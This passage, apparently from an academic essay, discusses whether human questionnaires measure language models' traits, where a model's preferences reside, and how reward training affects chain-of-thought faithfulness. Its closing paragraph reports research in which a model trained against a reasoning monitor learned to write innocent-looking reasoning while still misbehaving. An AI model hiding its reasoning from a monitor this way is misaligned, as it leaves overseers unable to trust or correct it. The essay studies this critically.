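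The models' answers were fairly stable when the researchers reworded the questions, but much less so when they reversed the order of the answer options. Scores on different tests correlated with one another roughly as they do in people. But the scores didn't predict how the models behaved, and for sexism and racism the correlations with behavior were negative. Models that seemed less sexist on the questionnaire tended to write letters with more gender bias.

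Developers may have trained models to reject openly sexist statements without changing subtler habits in the models' writing. The negative correlations are uncertain, since there were only 17 models and many came from the same few families. Even so, we can't assume that a questionnaire that predicts people's behaviour will also predict a model's.

Millière and Rathkopf would probably reply that some human tests are unfair to models. They cite a study in which people handled deeply nested sentences better than models did. But the people had received instructions and practice. When another researcher gave models a few examples, the models did as well as the people or better. Jung and colleagues also conclude that researchers should adapt human tests for models instead of abandoning them.

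Adapting a test won't settle whose preferences it measures. Jung and colleagues treat each model as an individual but acknowledge that it might be more like a population. Researchers usually check whether a test's questions measure the same trait by giving the test to a sample of individuals, but they don't know how to draw such a sample from a single model. Some have created one by giving the model many personas.

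When Anna tells a researcher that she prefers jazz, the preference is hers, but when a language model gives the same answer, the preference might belong to the weights, which can produce text in many voices, or to the assistant character that developers trained, or it might exist only in the current conversation. We therefore can't draw a conclusion about "the model" from one answer the way we might about Anna. The table shows how a researcher could try to separate these three possibilities.

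| If the preference belongs to | The assistant in new chats | The same weights playing another character | The assistant after a different opening to the chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | Stays the same | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| The assistant character | Stays the same | May change | Stays the same |
| The conversation | May change | May change | May change |

Real preferences may not fit in a single row of the table. For example, the octopus answers in Schwitzgebel's test could come from a stable tendency in the assistant, which it uses to construct a new ranking in each conversation. A model playing another character might also be predicting what that character would prefer, so a change in the third column is hard to interpret.

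People aren't perfectly unified either. Many of Zaller and Feldman's survey respondents also changed their answers, and we still treat each as one person. Chalmers proposes "generalized" attitudes, which would include a thermostat's goal of keeping a room at 70 degrees. This makes it reasonable to study a model's preferences without deciding whether it has a mind. But a thermostat is one device with one setting, so we can't use the proposal to decide whether a preference belongs to the weights, the character or the chat.

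### Text that earns a reward

Developers often train reasoning models with reinforcement learning. The model writes many chains of thought for a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the kinds of text that led to correct answers more likely. Kambhampati and colleagues stress that this process usually rewards only the answer, so it doesn't require the steps to be true. People may learn to give reasons that please others, but nobody raises children by rewarding whatever they say before a correct answer.

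We therefore can't assume that a phrase in a chain of thought has the same function as it does in speech. DeepSeek highlighted an "aha" in its R1 model's reasoning that seemed to mark a sudden insight. Kambhampati and colleagues object that the word expressed no internal change, since the only difference afterwards was one extra token in the model's text. This goes too far, because the activations that made "aha" likely may have reflected a real change, even though the word alone isn't evidence of one.

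The length of the text is a poor measure of effort for a similar reason. When Kambhampati and colleagues trained a model on complicated mazes and then gave it a space with no walls, it often wrote extremely long reasoning for a problem that needed hardly any. They also argue that R1's training spread each reward evenly over all the tokens in a chain, which encouraged longer chains whether or not the reasoning was better.

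In another of their maze experiments, some models learned from correct search steps and others from steps taken from different mazes. Both groups solved new mazes well, while models trained on a mixture of the two did worse. Reinforcement learning then improved the accuracy of the models trained on mismatched steps, although the steps they produced remained almost entirely invalid. The researchers suggest that a consistent pattern in the training text matters more than whether the text makes sense.

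These were small models trained to imitate a search program, so the result may not apply to large models first trained on human writing. When Qwen3-8B counted coin tosses in writing, its estimate followed the count even when the count was wrong, so what it wrote mattered. Training for correct answers also doesn't always make a model's reasoning less open. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* cites a study by Chua and Evans in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which hadn't received the same reasoning training.

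Researchers can study the effect of rewards directly in models because they can train copies of one model with different rewards, whereas they can't raise the same person twice. For example, they could reward one copy for correct answers alone and another for correct answers with valid steps. They could then change the factor that each copy gave as its reason and check whether its answer changed, which would show which copy's reasons were faithful.

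A defender of the comparison might say that this holds models to a higher standard than people, who also rationalise. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses what the philosopher Cameron Buckner called anthropofabulation, the bias of judging non-humans against an inflated idea of human competence. If people often misstate their reasons, a model that does the same hasn't fallen below the human standard.

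*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* gives three reasons for holding models to a stricter standard than people. We can check what people say in important matters against documents and other evidence, while users often take a chain of thought at face value. People aren't normally trained in ways that separate what they say from what they think. And we may inspect a model's activations, while inspecting a person's thoughts in similar ways would be wrong or illegal.

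The point about training is the strongest. The paper cites work by Baker and colleagues in which developers based part of a model's reward on a monitor's assessment of its reasoning. The model learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while it continued to misbehave. A person can learn to hide her motives too, but she usually knows that she is hiding them. Training could produce the same behaviour without any part of the model representing the text as a lie, so an experiment that looked only for signs of deceit could miss the behaviour.
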